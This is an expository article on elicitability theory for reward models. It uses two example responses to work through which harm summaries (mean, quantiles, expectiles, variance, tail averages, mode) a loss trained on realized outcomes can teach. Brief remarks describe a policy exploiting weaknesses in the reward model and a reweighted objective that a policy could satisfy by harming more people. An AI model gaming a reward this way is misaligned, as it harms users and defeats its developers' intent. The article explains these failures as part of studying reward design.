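# Which risk and preference quantities reward models can learn from outcome feedback alone

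## Reward models, realized outcomes and what a loss teaches a model to report

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, usually a judgement of how good or harmful the response is. Developers train language models to produce responses that score well, so the language model optimizes whatever the number summarizes. The number is always a summary, since two people who read the same medical advice may act on it differently, with different results, and one score has to cover both. It could be the average harm, a level that harm rarely exceeds, or the worst harm that can occur. When the only evidence is what happened after each response, a reward model can learn some of these summaries but not others. The theory of elicitability, which grew out of statistical work on forecasting, explains which ones it can learn.

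### From a score to a trained policy

Developers usually build a reward model out of a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, describes the standard method, which is to replace a pretrained model's final layer, the one that predicts the next word, with a "head" that maps the model's internal representation of the prompt $x$ and response $y$ to a single number $r(x,y)$. In LLaMA 7B, a mid-sized open model, that representation is a list of 4,096 numbers, which the head reduces to one.

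The language model in training is the policy, written $\pi(y\mid x)$: for each prompt, a probability distribution over responses. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second term is a penalty, of strength $\tau$, on drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. As Liu and colleagues explain, without it the policy may learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of getting better. The penalty is optional in current practice. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained their policies with effectively no such term, and standardized the rewards within each group of responses to the same prompt. The core is the same either way: the policy shifts probability toward responses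 with a higher expected score. If the reward model scores harm, developers flip the sign and the policy shifts toward lower scores.

Chance enters this process twice, first when the policy samples a response and again when that response has consequences in the world. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) addresses the first kind of chance by predicting how well a language model's responses to a prompt will score on average, before the model has written any of them. Elicitability, as applied here, concerns the second kind. Even for a fixed prompt and response, the harm that follows can vary because users differ, the same code runs on different inputs, or graders disagree.

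### Three kinds of feedback

Some tasks have a pass/fail check, such as whether a program passes its unit tests or whether a final answer in mathematics is correct. A developer can use the result directly as the reward or train a model to predict it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert uses "outcome reward model" for a network that learns the probability that an answer is correct from examples labelled 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect). Each example has its own label, so training doesn't require comparisons between responses.

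Checks of this kind need a clear ground truth, and as *RubricHub* (2026) notes, that makes them hard to apply to open-ended tasks. Graded outcomes fill part of the gap. A human may rate a response from 1 to 5, or a second language model may work through a rubric. In the scheme that Plesner and colleagues use for medical questions, a rubric is a list of criteria with weights $w_j$, some of them negative, and a grader model returns a verdict $V_j$ of 1 or 0 on each. The grade is

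$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j V_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}.$$

With weights 5, 3 and −4, a response that meets the first criterion and commits the fault named in the third gets (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125. A rubric grades the text of the response. A harm score that someone assigns after seeing the response's consequences is also a graded outcome. This kind matters most here because the score can be small nearly always but occasionally enormous.

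The third kind of feedback is a preference comparison. An annotator picks one of two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns scores that make the observed choices likely. This usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two scores. According to *Expected Reward Prediction*, the large majority of reward models in practical use learn relative quality this way. A comparison records only which response the annotator preferred and includes no measurement of harm, so a theory about numbers observed after a response applies less directly to comparisons than to checks and grades.

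*Learning from World Feedback* (2026) argues that a language model's internal signals of confidence, such as the probability it assigns to its own text, are not safety signals by default, and that developers should test any stand-in for harm against actual harm labels before rewarding it. When that check is unavailable during training, or the outcome arrives late, the paper recommends a reward model trained on outcomes.

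### Two responses with the same average harm

The *outcome* $Y$ is the number someone observes after a response, here a harm score where higher is worse. The *report* $r$ is the number the model outputs about the distribution of outcomes. A *quantity* (statisticians also call it a property or functional) is a rule that assigns a value to each distribution of outcomes, such as its mean or maximum.

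A prompt might have two possible responses. Response A always causes harm 2. Response B causes no harm with probability 0.98 and harm 100 with probability 0.02. A might be advice that wastes a little of everyone's time, and B might be advice that suits nearly everyone but badly injures one reader in fifty.

| Quantity | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | probability-weighted average of outcomes | 2 | 2 |
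| Variance | mean squared distance from the mean | 0 | 196 |
| 95% quantile | smallest level that outcomes stay at or below with probability at least 0.95 | 2 | 0 |
| 95% tail average | mean of the worst 5% of outcomes | 2 | 40 |
| Maximum | smallest level that outcomes exceed with probability zero | 2 | 100 |

B has a mean harm of 0.02 × 100 = 2. Its mean squared harm is 0.02 × 100² = 200, so its variance is 200 − 2² = 196. The worst 5% of cases are the 2% with harm 100 and another 3% with no harm, so their average harm is (0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 0)/0.05 = 40.

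The 95% quantile of harm is 0 for B and 2 for A, so it ranks B as safer. Finance calls this quantity value at risk, and people use it when they worry about bad cases. But B does no harm 98% of the time, so its disaster lies beyond the 95% level and doesn't affect the quantile. The quantile would still be 0 if the harm were a million instead of 100. At the 99% level the ranking flips, with 100 for B and 2 for A. The mean harm is the same for both responses.

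### What it means for a loss to elicit a quantity

A *loss* (or scoring function) $L(r,y)$ is a penalty computed from one report and one realized outcome. Training adjusts the model to make the average penalty small. Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, give the definition that connects the two: a loss *elicits* a quantity $\Gamma$ if, for every distribution $p$ in the class under consideration, $\Gamma(p)$ is the one report that minimizes the expected loss,

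$$\{\Gamma(p)\}=\arg\min_r\; \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p}\,[L(r,Y)].$$

A quantity is *elicitable* if some loss elicits it. The definition requires a single best report because otherwise a constant loss, which all reports minimize equally well, would elicit every quantity. The class of distributions also matters, because a narrow class makes the task trivial. If A and B were the only possible distributions, it would be easy to design a loss whose best report was 2 for A and 40 for B, and the model would only have to distinguish A from B. It is harder to find a loss that works across a wide range of distributions that nobody has listed in advance.

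Squared error, $L(r,y)=(r-y)^2$, elicits the mean, and a little calculus is enough to show it. Suppose $Y$ has mean $\mu$ and a finite variance. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,(r-Y)^2=r^2-2r\mu+\mathbb{E}[Y^2].$$

The derivative with respect to $r$ is $2r-2\mu$, which is zero only at $r=\mu$. The second derivative is 2, so this point is the only minimum. For response B, the expected loss is $(r-2)^2+196$. It is lowest, at 196, when the model reports 2, even though a harm of 2 never occurs. Reporting 0 gives an expected loss of 200, and reporting 50 gives 2,500.

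The same argument covers pass/fail feedback, where the mean of the 0-or-1 outcome is the probability of passing. If a response passes with probability $p$ and the model reports $q$, the standard loss (binary cross-entropy) has expected value $-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$, with its only minimum at $q=p$. Pass/fail outcomes are also an easy case because $p$ determines the whole distribution, and therefore the variance, $p(1-p)$, and any other summary. With graded harm, a single number no longer determines the distribution, since A and B have the same mean but different distributions.

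Absolute error, $L(r,y)=|r-y|$, elicits the median, the level with half of the probability on either side. If there are several medians, they all minimize the expected loss. For response B and any report between 0 and 100, the expected absolute error is $0.98r+0.02(100-r)=2+0.96r$, which is smallest at $r=0$. An engineer who replaces squared error with absolute error, perhaps because a few extreme outcomes were making training unstable, changes the model's report on B from 2 to 0, even with the same network, data and optimizer. The model now reports the median instead of the mean, and A looks more harmful than B.

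Training can find the mean or median of a distribution that the developer never sees, even though a typical dataset holds only one outcome per response. Frongillo and Waggoner explain why this is enough in principle in their 2024 survey, *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*. Training minimizes the loss averaged over all examples. If the network is flexible enough to fit each input separately, then with enough data its report for a given input approaches the one that minimizes expected loss under the distribution of outcomes for that input. This is the conditional mean under squared error and the conditional median under absolute error. If the network is too rigid, its reports are a compromise between inputs.

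A loss that doesn't match the quantity a model reports can also make a good model score worse than a useless one. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and scored three forecasters on it. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the data and reported the true mean for each day. An "optimist" reported 5 every day, and a "pessimist" 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a lower average absolute error than the statistician (0.96 to 0.97), and the optimist had a lower average relative error, which is the miss divided by the forecast (0.87 to 0.97). A forecaster with the same knowledge as the statistician reduced the average absolute error to 0.86 by reporting the median, which suits that loss, instead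 of the mean. Comparisons of two reward models on held-out outcomes can be misleading in the same way if the loss doesn't match what the models report.

### Learnable, learned, worth minimizing

A model may fail to learn a quantity from the available data even if some loss elicits it. Squared error elicits the mean, but 100 independent outcomes of response B have a 0.98¹⁰⁰ chance, about 13%, of containing no harm, and a model fitted only to such a sample would report 0. The average of $n$ outcomes of B has a standard error of $14/\sqrt{n}$, so reducing the error to 0.2 takes 4,900 outcomes. A real reward model pools evidence across similar prompts, which helps if rare harms resemble one another and does little if they don't. More data fixes this problem, but if the loss is mismatched, it only makes the model's estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. A quantity that no loss elicits can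 still be estimated from data. Anyone with many outcomes of B can sort them, average the worst 5% and get close to 40, even though the theory rules out a loss that makes this number the best single report.

No theorem about losses settles whether a policy *should* minimize the quantity. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) criticizes Safe RLHF, a method that trains a separate model of harm and caps expected harm, because such a cap guarantees nothing about tail or worst-case outcomes. The cap treats A and B alike. That may be right if harms add up, as lost minutes do, because A and B then do the same total damage over many users. It is much harder to defend if a harm of 100 means a death. A quantity can also be learnable and still be a poor target, as quantiles show. They can be learned with the pinball loss, an asymmetric version of absolute error that Ince, Moresco and colleagues (2025)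 list among the classical examples in *Constructing elicitable risk measures*. Developers already use this loss on reward models. For example, a baseline in *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) reports 11 quantiles of the probability that a partly finished solution will succeed. But a policy that minimized the 95% quantile of harm would still choose B, even if the quantile were learned well.

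Most of the theory about which quantities have a suitable loss predates reward models for chatbots. In 1971 Leonard Savage characterized the losses that elicit an average. Kent Osband posed the general problem in unpublished work of 1985 and found a condition that every elicitable quantity must meet. Nicolas Lambert (not the Lambert of the textbook), David Pennock and Yoav Shoham coined the word "elicitable" in 2008. Gneiting's paper, published in 2011, brought these results together and proved that the tail average is not elicitable. This was a problem for finance, where the tail average was a popular measure of risk, and *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) treated elicitability as one criterion for choosing among such measures. Fissler and Ziegel's *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) lists the variance alongside the tail average among the quantities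 that fail. Both fail because of how they behave when two distributions are mixed, so no loss can make 196 or 40 the best single report for B and also make the correct value the best report for every other distribution in a broad class.

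## The mixture test for what a loss can teach

Response B is a mixture of two certain outcomes, 0 with probability 98% and 100 with probability 2%. Each certain outcome has zero variance, but B has a variance of 196. Osband found in 1985 that if two distributions share a value of an elicitable quantity, every mixture of them must have that value too. No loss can therefore elicit the variance. Statisticians call Osband's condition *convexity of the level sets*, where a level set is the collection of all distributions that share one value of the quantity.

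### Why the condition holds

Suppose a loss $L$ elicits a quantity $\Gamma$, and two distributions $p_0$ and $p_1$ have the same value $t$. Let $p_\lambda$ be the mixture that draws from $p_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and from $p_0$ otherwise. Expected loss is linear in the distribution, so for any report $r$

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\lambda}L(r,Y)=(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}L(r,Y)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{p_1}L(r,Y).$$

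Both expectations on the right are minimized only at $r=t$, because $L$ elicits $\Gamma$. Their weighted sum is therefore also minimized only at $t$, so the best report for the mixture is $t$, and $\Gamma(p_\lambda)=t$.

Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014) give essentially this proof in *Elicitation and Identification of Properties*. The proof assumes only that the loss scores one outcome at a time and that training averages the scores. The loss can have any shape, and could be discontinuous or even the output of another neural network.

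Mixtures also occur in ordinary training. If a network's internal representation doesn't separate two kinds of prompt, the network has to give both the same report, which is fitted to a mixture of their outcomes.

### Variance and tail averages fail

A response that certainly causes harm 0 and one that certainly causes harm 10 both have variance 0. Their even mixture is a coin flip between 0 and 10, with mean 5. Both outcomes lie 5 away from the mean, so the variance is 25. If some loss elicited the variance, the best report under that loss would be 0 for each certain response and therefore also 0 for the coin flip, whose variance is 25.

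Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, works out the general formula. For distributions with means $\mu_0,\mu_1$ and variances $\sigma_0^2,\sigma_1^2$, the mixture has variance

$$(1-\lambda)\sigma_0^2+\lambda\sigma_1^2+\lambda(1-\lambda)(\mu_0-\mu_1)^2.$$

The last term causes the problem, and it is positive whenever the means differ. It is 0.25 × 10² = 25 for the coin flip and 0.98 × 0.02 × 100² = 196 for B.

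Tail averages fail in a less obvious way. The arithmetic is easiest for the average of the worst half of outcomes:

| Distribution | Chance of harm 0 | Chance of harm 2 | Chance of harm 4 | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Gamble | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Even mixture | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 2.5 |

The gamble has too few 4s to fill its worst half, so the rest is zeros and the average is 2. In the mixture, 2s from the certain response replace those zeros, and the average is (0.125 × 4 + 0.375 × 2)/0.5 = 2.5. The same happens further out in the tail. B and a response that certainly causes harm 40 both have a 95% tail average of 40, but the tail average of their even mixture is (0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 40)/0.05 = 52.

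Means pass the test, since mixing two distributions with mean 2 gives another with mean 2. Quantiles also pass, because if 95% of outcomes are at or below $t$ in both groups, the same is true of the pooled group. *Lambda-quantiles under the microscope* (2026) applies the test to quantiles whose probability level varies with the size of the outcome instead of staying fixed at, say, 95%. Those whose level falls as outcomes grow always pass, but some of the others fail.

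### The mode passes and still has no loss

Only failing the test is conclusive, because some quantities pass even though no loss can teach them. The standard example is the mode, the most likely outcome, which on a continuous scale is the point where the probability density peaks. If two densities both peak at a harm of 3, any mixture of them also peaks there, so the mode passes.

On a scale with separate grades, such as 1 to 5, a simple loss elicits the mode. A penalty of 1 for any miss and 0 for a hit has expected value $1-P(Y=r)$, which is lowest when the reported grade $r$ is the most likely one. But in 2014 Claudio Heinrich proved that no loss elicits the mode across all distributions with a density. His proof relied on densities with a tall, thin peak that contains almost no probability, so even a very large sample may include nothing near the mode. Real data rarely look like that,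 and Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) concede in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* that this limits the result's practical relevance. They also prove that the mode still isn't elicitable when every density is continuous and has only one peak.

Their proof starts with a density that is almost flat between two levels $a$ and $b$, with a slight peak at $x_1$. A loss that elicits the mode must have a lower expected value for the report $x_1$ than for any other report $x_2$ in the interval. As the peak flattens, the distribution of outcomes becomes uniform on $[a,b]$, and in the limit the average loss of $x_1$ is no higher than that of $x_2$. Densities with a slight peak at $x_2$ have the same limit, which gives the opposite inequality. The two reports therefore have equal average loss over the interval.

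This holds for every interval that contains both points. By comparing intervals, Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler show that the two reports have the same loss at almost every outcome that isn't between $x_1$ and $x_2$, and they use a further argument for the outcomes in between. So the loss doesn't depend on the report, and it can't elicit anything.

A common substitute for the mode is the midpoint of whichever interval of a fixed width contains the most probability. This midpoint does have a loss, which is 1 if the outcome misses the report by more than half the width and 0 otherwise. Narrower intervals bring the midpoint closer to the mode but contain less data. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, recount a simulation in which Heinrich tried six widths on a density with two peaks. The estimate was closer to the higher peak in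 at most 438 of 1,000 trials, fewer than the 500 or so expected from choosing a peak at random.

The maximum also passes the mixture test but has no loss. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) give a separate proof of this in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*.

### When passing is enough

For many quantities, though, passing the test guarantees that a suitable loss exists. Nicolas Lambert proved this for finitely many outcomes, and Steinwart and colleagues proved it for outcomes in general. Their theorem covers quantities with a single real value, over the class of all distributions that have a bounded density relative to some fixed finite measure. For harm scores from 0 to 100, that measure could combine ordinary length along the scale with a point mass at 0 for responses that do no harm.

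The quantity must be continuous, so shifting a little probability changes its value only a little. It must also be *strictly locally non-constant*, meaning that arbitrarily small changes to a density can raise or lower the quantity, unless it is already at the edge of its range. Under these assumptions, a quantity is elicitable exactly when its level sets are convex.

The theorem doesn't cover the mode because the mode isn't continuous. A tiny change in the distribution can move the peak from one end of the scale to the other. The theorem's assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, losses exist for the mean even when harm has no upper limit, although the mean isn't continuous in this sense either, since moving a millionth of the probability to a harm of a billion raises it by about 1,000.

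The proof connects the mixture test to an actual loss by way of an *identification function*, a function $V(r,y)$ whose expected value is zero exactly when the report is correct:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p}\,V(r,Y)=0\iff r=\Gamma(p).$$

For the mean, $V(r,y)=r-y$ works. Under response B its expected value is $r-2$, so a report of 50 gives 48, a report of 0 gives −2, and only a report of 2 gives zero. The sign shows which way to correct the report. For the quantile at level $\alpha$, $V(r,y)$ is $1-\alpha$ if the outcome is at or below the report and $-\alpha$ if it is above. The expected value is then the probability that the outcome is at or below $r$, minus $\alpha$.

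For a fixed $r$, the equation $\mathbb{E}\,V(r,Y)=0$ is linear in the distribution, so it describes a flat slice through the space of all distributions. Steinwart and colleagues find this slice with a separation argument. If a continuous quantity has convex level sets, then the distributions with values below $r$ form a convex set, and so do those with values above $r$. A flat surface can separate the two sets, and its coefficients, one for each possible outcome, are the numbers $V(r,y)$. Adding these up over a range of reports gives a loss. For means and quantiles it can take the form

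$$L(r,y)=\int_y^r V(s,y)\,ds.$$

With $V(s,y)=2(s-y)$ this is squared error, and with the quantile's $V$ it is the pinball loss. Losses built this way are also *order-sensitive*, meaning that if two reports are both too high or both too low, the one further from the truth has the higher expected loss. The expected loss, as a function of the report, therefore has no second local minimum where training could get stuck.

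The adding-up step is difficult because the separation argument picks $V$ separately for each $r$, and these choices have to fit together well enough for the integral to be defined. Steinwart and colleagues found that Lambert's 2012 proof of this step fails when there are infinitely many outcomes, and they gave a different proof.

Finocchiaro and Frongillo (2018) proved in *Convex Elicitation of Continuous Properties* that if there are only finitely many outcomes, an elicitable continuous quantity has a convex loss, the kind that is easiest to minimize. These results don't automatically carry over to reports made up of several numbers. Frongillo and Kash (2015) showed in *Vector-Valued Property Elicitation* that convex level sets don't guarantee a loss for such reports.

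### Computing a quantity from an elicitable one

A quantity that fails the test may still be a function of one that passes. Frongillo and Kash use the squared mean as an example. If scores run from −1 (helpful) to 1 (harmful), a guaranteed −1 and a guaranteed 1 both have a squared mean of 1, but a 50/50 mixture of them has a squared mean of 0. No loss elicits the squared mean, but a model can learn the mean from squared error, and a developer can square its output.

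Squaring causes the failure because it merges the distributions with mean −1 and those with mean 1 into a single level set. A one-to-one function never merges level sets. By the *revelation principle*, which Brehmer credits to Osband, a one-to-one function of a quantity is elicitable exactly when the quantity itself is. If harm is never negative, squaring is one-to-one, so the squared mean is elicitable. The principle also implies that asking a model for the standard deviation instead of the variance doesn't help, since each determines the other.

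### Pass/fail outcomes and other small classes

The proof of Osband's condition applies only if the mixture belongs to the class of distributions under consideration. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* notes that a loss that works for one class also works for any smaller class. Shrinking the class can also make more quantities elicitable. If every distribution in the class has mean zero, for example, the variance is the mean of $Y^2$, so squared error on $y^2$ elicits it. Brehmer's statement that the variance is "not elicitable" is shorthand for a claim about reasonably rich classes.

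Pass/fail outcomes are the small class that matters most in practice. If a response passes with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) points out that the variance isn't elicitable even here. Pass probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 both give a variance of 0.16, but their even mixture, with a pass probability of 0.5, gives 0.25. A model can still learn $p$, though, and a developer can compute the variance from it. The developer can also compute the tail average from $p$. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, a 2% chance of failure gives a 95% tail average of 0.02/0.05 = 0.4.

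This exception still holds when a network can't tell two kinds of prompt apart and so pools their outcomes. A mixture of pass/fail distributions is another pass/fail distribution, so one probability still describes the outcomes.

Responses A and B show that when harm is graded, no formula can recover the variance or the tail average from the mean. Frongillo and Kash observe that a distribution over $n$ possible outcomes takes at most $n-1$ numbers to specify, because the last probability follows from the others. That is one number for a pass/fail check, four for a rating from 1 to 5, and 100 for whole-number harm scores from 0 to 100. On a continuous scale, no finite number of reports is enough to identify every distribution in a rich class.

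A developer could also shrink the class of distributions by assuming that the true one belongs to a known family with a few unknown parameters. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) deals with this approach. If harm followed an exponential distribution, for instance, the mean would determine the whole distribution. A mean of 2 would imply a variance of 4 and a 95% tail average of 2(1 + ln 20), or about 8. B's actual figures are 196 and 40. Even if the assumption held for each kind of prompt separately, it would fail for the pooled data, because a mixture of different exponential distributions isn't exponential.

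### How many numbers a model must report

If one number isn't enough, a model can report several. The *elicitation complexity* of a quantity $\Gamma$ is the smallest $k$ for which some loss elicits a list of $k$ numbers, $\hat\Gamma(p)$, and some function $f$ computes the quantity from the list:

$$\Gamma(p)=f\big(\hat\Gamma(p)\big),\qquad \hat\Gamma(p)\in\mathbb{R}^k.$$

The squared mean has complexity 1. Frongillo and Kash prove that the variance and the tail average have complexity 2. In a reward model, $k$ is the number of outputs of the head, so a complexity of 2 is a minor obstacle. For LLaMA 7B, a second output from a linear head adds only about 4,096 weights. But entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, has complexity $n-1$ when there are $n$ possible outcomes, the same as the entire distribution.

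The definition needs to restrict the list $\hat\Gamma$, because otherwise every quantity has complexity 1. A single real number can encode any amount of information. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324. A similar code can pack a whole distribution into one number, and some loss elicits that number because losses for whole distributions exist. Reporting this number would be useless in practice, because a network's output is accurate to only a few digits and nearly all the information would be in later digits.

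Frongillo and Kash exclude these codes by requiring the list to be identifiable, meaning that $k$ equations of the form $\mathbb{E}\,V(r,Y)=0$ determine each of its level sets. Other researchers require continuity, or a separate loss for each number in the list. Brehmer and Strokorb warn that the same quantity can have different complexities under different conditions, so a stated complexity means little without its conditions.

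Even with this restriction, the number of equations can be a poor guide to the number of reports. The $n$th central moment is the mean of $(Y-\mu)^n$, where $\mu$ is the mean of $Y$, and for $n=2$ it is the variance. Two equations are enough to identify the mean $m$ and the $n$th central moment $c$ together:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y-m]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[(Y-m)^n-c]=0.$$

A model sometimes needs more than two outputs to learn a quantity from a loss on single outcomes. Jia (2026), in *An Unbounded Gap Between Identification and Identifiable Elicitation*, proved that the $n$th central moment requires exactly $n$ outputs, as Frongillo and Kash had conjectured in 2015. The fourth central moment therefore requires four. Skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, requires three, and kurtosis, which measures how heavy its tails are, requires four.

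No finite number of outputs is enough to determine the mode. Dearborn and Frongillo prove this for identifiable lists by building a density out of separate bumps of nearly equal height, with more bumps than there are equations. Changing the heights can then always make a different bump the tallest while every equation still holds. The two densities produce identical reports but have different modes, so no function of the reports can give the mode.

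## Averages, quantiles and expectiles: quantities a single output can learn

A network with a single output can learn more than the mean. Frongillo and Kash observe that research has mostly found financial risk measures not to be elicitable, with expected utility and a family of generalized quantiles as the notable exceptions. The table shows the main exceptions for response A, which always causes harm 2, and response B, which causes harm 100 with probability 0.02 and no harm otherwise. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise.

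| Quantity | Loss for report $r$ and outcome $y$ | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $(r-y)^2$ | 2 | 2 |
| Mean squared harm | $(r-y^2)^2$ | 4 | 200 |
| Probability of harm above 50 | $(r-\mathbf{1}\{y>50\})^2$ | 0 | 0.02 |
| 95% quantile | $(\mathbf{1}\{y\le r\}-0.95)(r-y)$ | 2 | 0 |
| 95% expectile | $\lvert\mathbf{1}\{y\le r\}-0.95\rvert\,(r-y)^2$ | 2 | 27.9 |
| Entropic risk, $\gamma=0.1$ | $e^{\gamma(y-r)}-\gamma(y-r)-1$ | 2 | 60.9 |

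### Averages of a transformed outcome

The proof that squared error elicits the mean also works for any number that a developer can compute from the outcome. Suppose $u(y)$ measures how bad a harm of level $y$ is. If the model trains on $(r-u(y))^2$, its best report is $\mathbb{E}[u(Y)]$. Brehmer notes that expectations of transformed outcomes are elicitable for this reason. Economists call this average an expected utility, although for harms $u$ measures disutility.

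The shape of $u$ determines how much rare disasters count. With $u(y)=y^2$, B scores 200 and A scores 4. With $u(y)=\sqrt{y}$, B scores 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and A about 1.4, so B looks safer. Outcome data can't show which function is right, because $u$ expresses a judgement about how much worse a harm of 100 is than a harm of 2. Developers have to make that judgement before training and retrain the model if they change it.

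Squared error is only one of many losses for an average. Brehmer shows that for any strictly convex, differentiable function $f$, the loss

$$L(r,y)=-f(r)-f'(r)(y-r)$$

elicits the mean. Choosing $f(r)=r^2$ gives squared error, apart from a term in $y$ that doesn't affect training, and binary cross-entropy also has this form. Squared error needs outcomes with a finite variance. Other choices, such as $f(r)=\sqrt{1+r^2}$, need only a finite mean, which is useful if harms are extremely heavy-tailed. All these losses have the same best report, but they penalize errors differently, so a network that is too rigid to fit every input may end up with different compromises.

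Reweighting the training examples, by contrast, changes the target. A developer might give severe outcomes extra weight so that the model doesn't neglect them. If an outcome $y$ gets weight $w(y)$, squared error elicits $\mathbb{E}[w(Y)\,Y]/\mathbb{E}[w(Y)]$, one of the ratios of expectations that Brehmer proves elicitable. With $w(y)=1+y$, the best report for B rises from 2 to 202/3, or about 67. If B then gets worse, so that the 98% of readers who previously came to no harm suffer a harm of 10, the report falls to about 24. This happens because each of those readers' weight rises from 1 to 11, which pulls the weighted average toward 10. A policy that minimized this quantity could therefore improve its score by harming more people.

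Choosing $u(y)=\mathbf{1}\{y>t\}$ gives the probability that harm exceeds a fixed threshold $t$. This turns a graded outcome into a pass/fail one, so cross-entropy works too. The probability is a natural target when there is an obvious line, such as an injury that needs hospital treatment. But all harms on the same side of the line count the same. At a threshold of 50, a harm of 49 counts as zero and a harm of a million counts no more than a harm of 51. The ranking also depends on the threshold, since at $t=1$ the probability is 1 for A and still 0.02 for B.

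### Quantiles and the pinball loss

With an exceedance probability, the developer fixes a level of harm and the model reports a probability. With a quantile, the developer fixes the probability $\alpha$ and the model reports the level. The pinball loss is

$$L(r,y)=(\mathbf{1}\{y\le r\}-\alpha)(r-y).$$

The penalty is $(1-\alpha)(r-y)$ if the outcome $y$ is at or below the report $r$, and $\alpha(y-r)$ if it is above. At $\alpha=0.95$, the penalty for each unit of underestimation is therefore 19 times the penalty for each unit of overestimation.

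Raising the report slightly adds to the penalty at a rate of $1-\alpha$ whenever the outcome is at or below $r$, and reduces it at a rate of $\alpha$ whenever the outcome is above. The slope of the expected loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,P(Y\le r)-\alpha\,P(Y>r)=P(Y\le r)-\alpha.$$

As $r$ increases, the expected loss falls while the probability of an outcome at or below $r$ is less than $\alpha$, and rises once that probability exceeds $\alpha$. The expected loss is therefore lowest at the $\alpha$-quantile. For B and reports between 0 and 100, the expected loss at the 95% level is $1.9+0.03r$, so the best report is 0. At the 99% level it is $1.98-0.01r$, so the best report is 100.

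At exactly 98% the slope is zero, and every report from 0 to 100 is equally good. Wang and Ziegel (2014), in *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability*, point out that quantiles are, strictly speaking, elicitable only as sets of values. They don't think this matters in applications, since a quantile is unique when outcomes have a positive density. This is more of a concern for harm scores, which often come in discrete grades, with a large share of zeros. If the chance of disaster in B rose from just under 2% to just over, the 98% quantile would jump from 0 to 100.

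Quantiles have the practical advantage of depending only on the order of the outcomes. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, gives a more general form of the loss, $(\mathbf{1}\{y\le r\}-\alpha)(g(r)-g(y))$, where $g$ is an increasing function. If graders relabelled B's disaster from 100 to 10, its mean would drop from 2 to 0.2, but its 99% quantile would still be the grade given to the disaster. Quantiles therefore suit ratings from 1 to 5, where nobody knows if the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 1 to 2.

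However, a quantile ignores how bad outcomes are beyond its level. Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, recommend *median shortfall*, the median of the worst outcomes instead of their mean. The median of the worst 5% is the 97.5% quantile, and for B it is still 0, because harm occurs in only 2% of cases, less than half of that worst 5%. Kou and Peng reply that tail averages can also miss a growing disaster if it becomes rarer as it grows. For example, a harm of 1,000 with probability 0.002 has a 95% tail average of 40, the same as B.

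Quantiles also don't average across responses the way expected utilities do. If a policy gives A half the time and B half the time, its expected disutility is the average of A's and B's expected disutilities. But the average of their 95% quantiles is 1, while the 95% quantile of the policy's harm is 2.

### Expectiles

Whitney Newey and James Powell introduced expectiles in 1987. The loss for an expectile at level $\tau$ combines the asymmetry of the pinball loss with squared distances,

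$$L(r,y)=\lvert\mathbf{1}\{y\le r\}-\tau\rvert\,(r-y)^2,$$

and setting the slope of its expected value to zero gives the condition

$$\tau\,\mathbb{E}[(Y-r)^+]=(1-\tau)\,\mathbb{E}[(r-Y)^+],$$

where $z^+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. At $\tau=0.5$ the expectile is the mean. At $\tau=0.95$, harm above the report counts 19 times as much as harm below it. For B the condition is $0.95\times0.02\,(100-r)=0.05\times0.98\,r$, so $r=1.9/0.068\approx27.9$.

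When a response has two possible outcomes, its expectile is the mean you get after multiplying the odds of the worse outcome by $\tau/(1-\tau)$. The odds of disaster in B are 1 to 49. Multiplying by 19 gives 19 to 49, or a probability of 27.9%, so the expectile is 27.9% of 100, or 27.9.

Unlike the quantile, the expectile depends on the size of the disaster. If the harm in B were a million instead of 100, the expectile would be about 279,000. But if harm is never negative, the condition above implies that the expectile is at most $\tau/(1-\tau)$ times the mean, which limits how cautious a policy that minimizes it can be. At the 95% level, the limit is 19 times the mean. A one-in-a-million chance of a harm of a million has a mean of 1, so its 95% expectile is just under 19, and a policy that minimized this expectile would prefer that risk to a certain harm of 20. Raising $\tau$ to 0.999 raises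 the limit to 999 times the mean.

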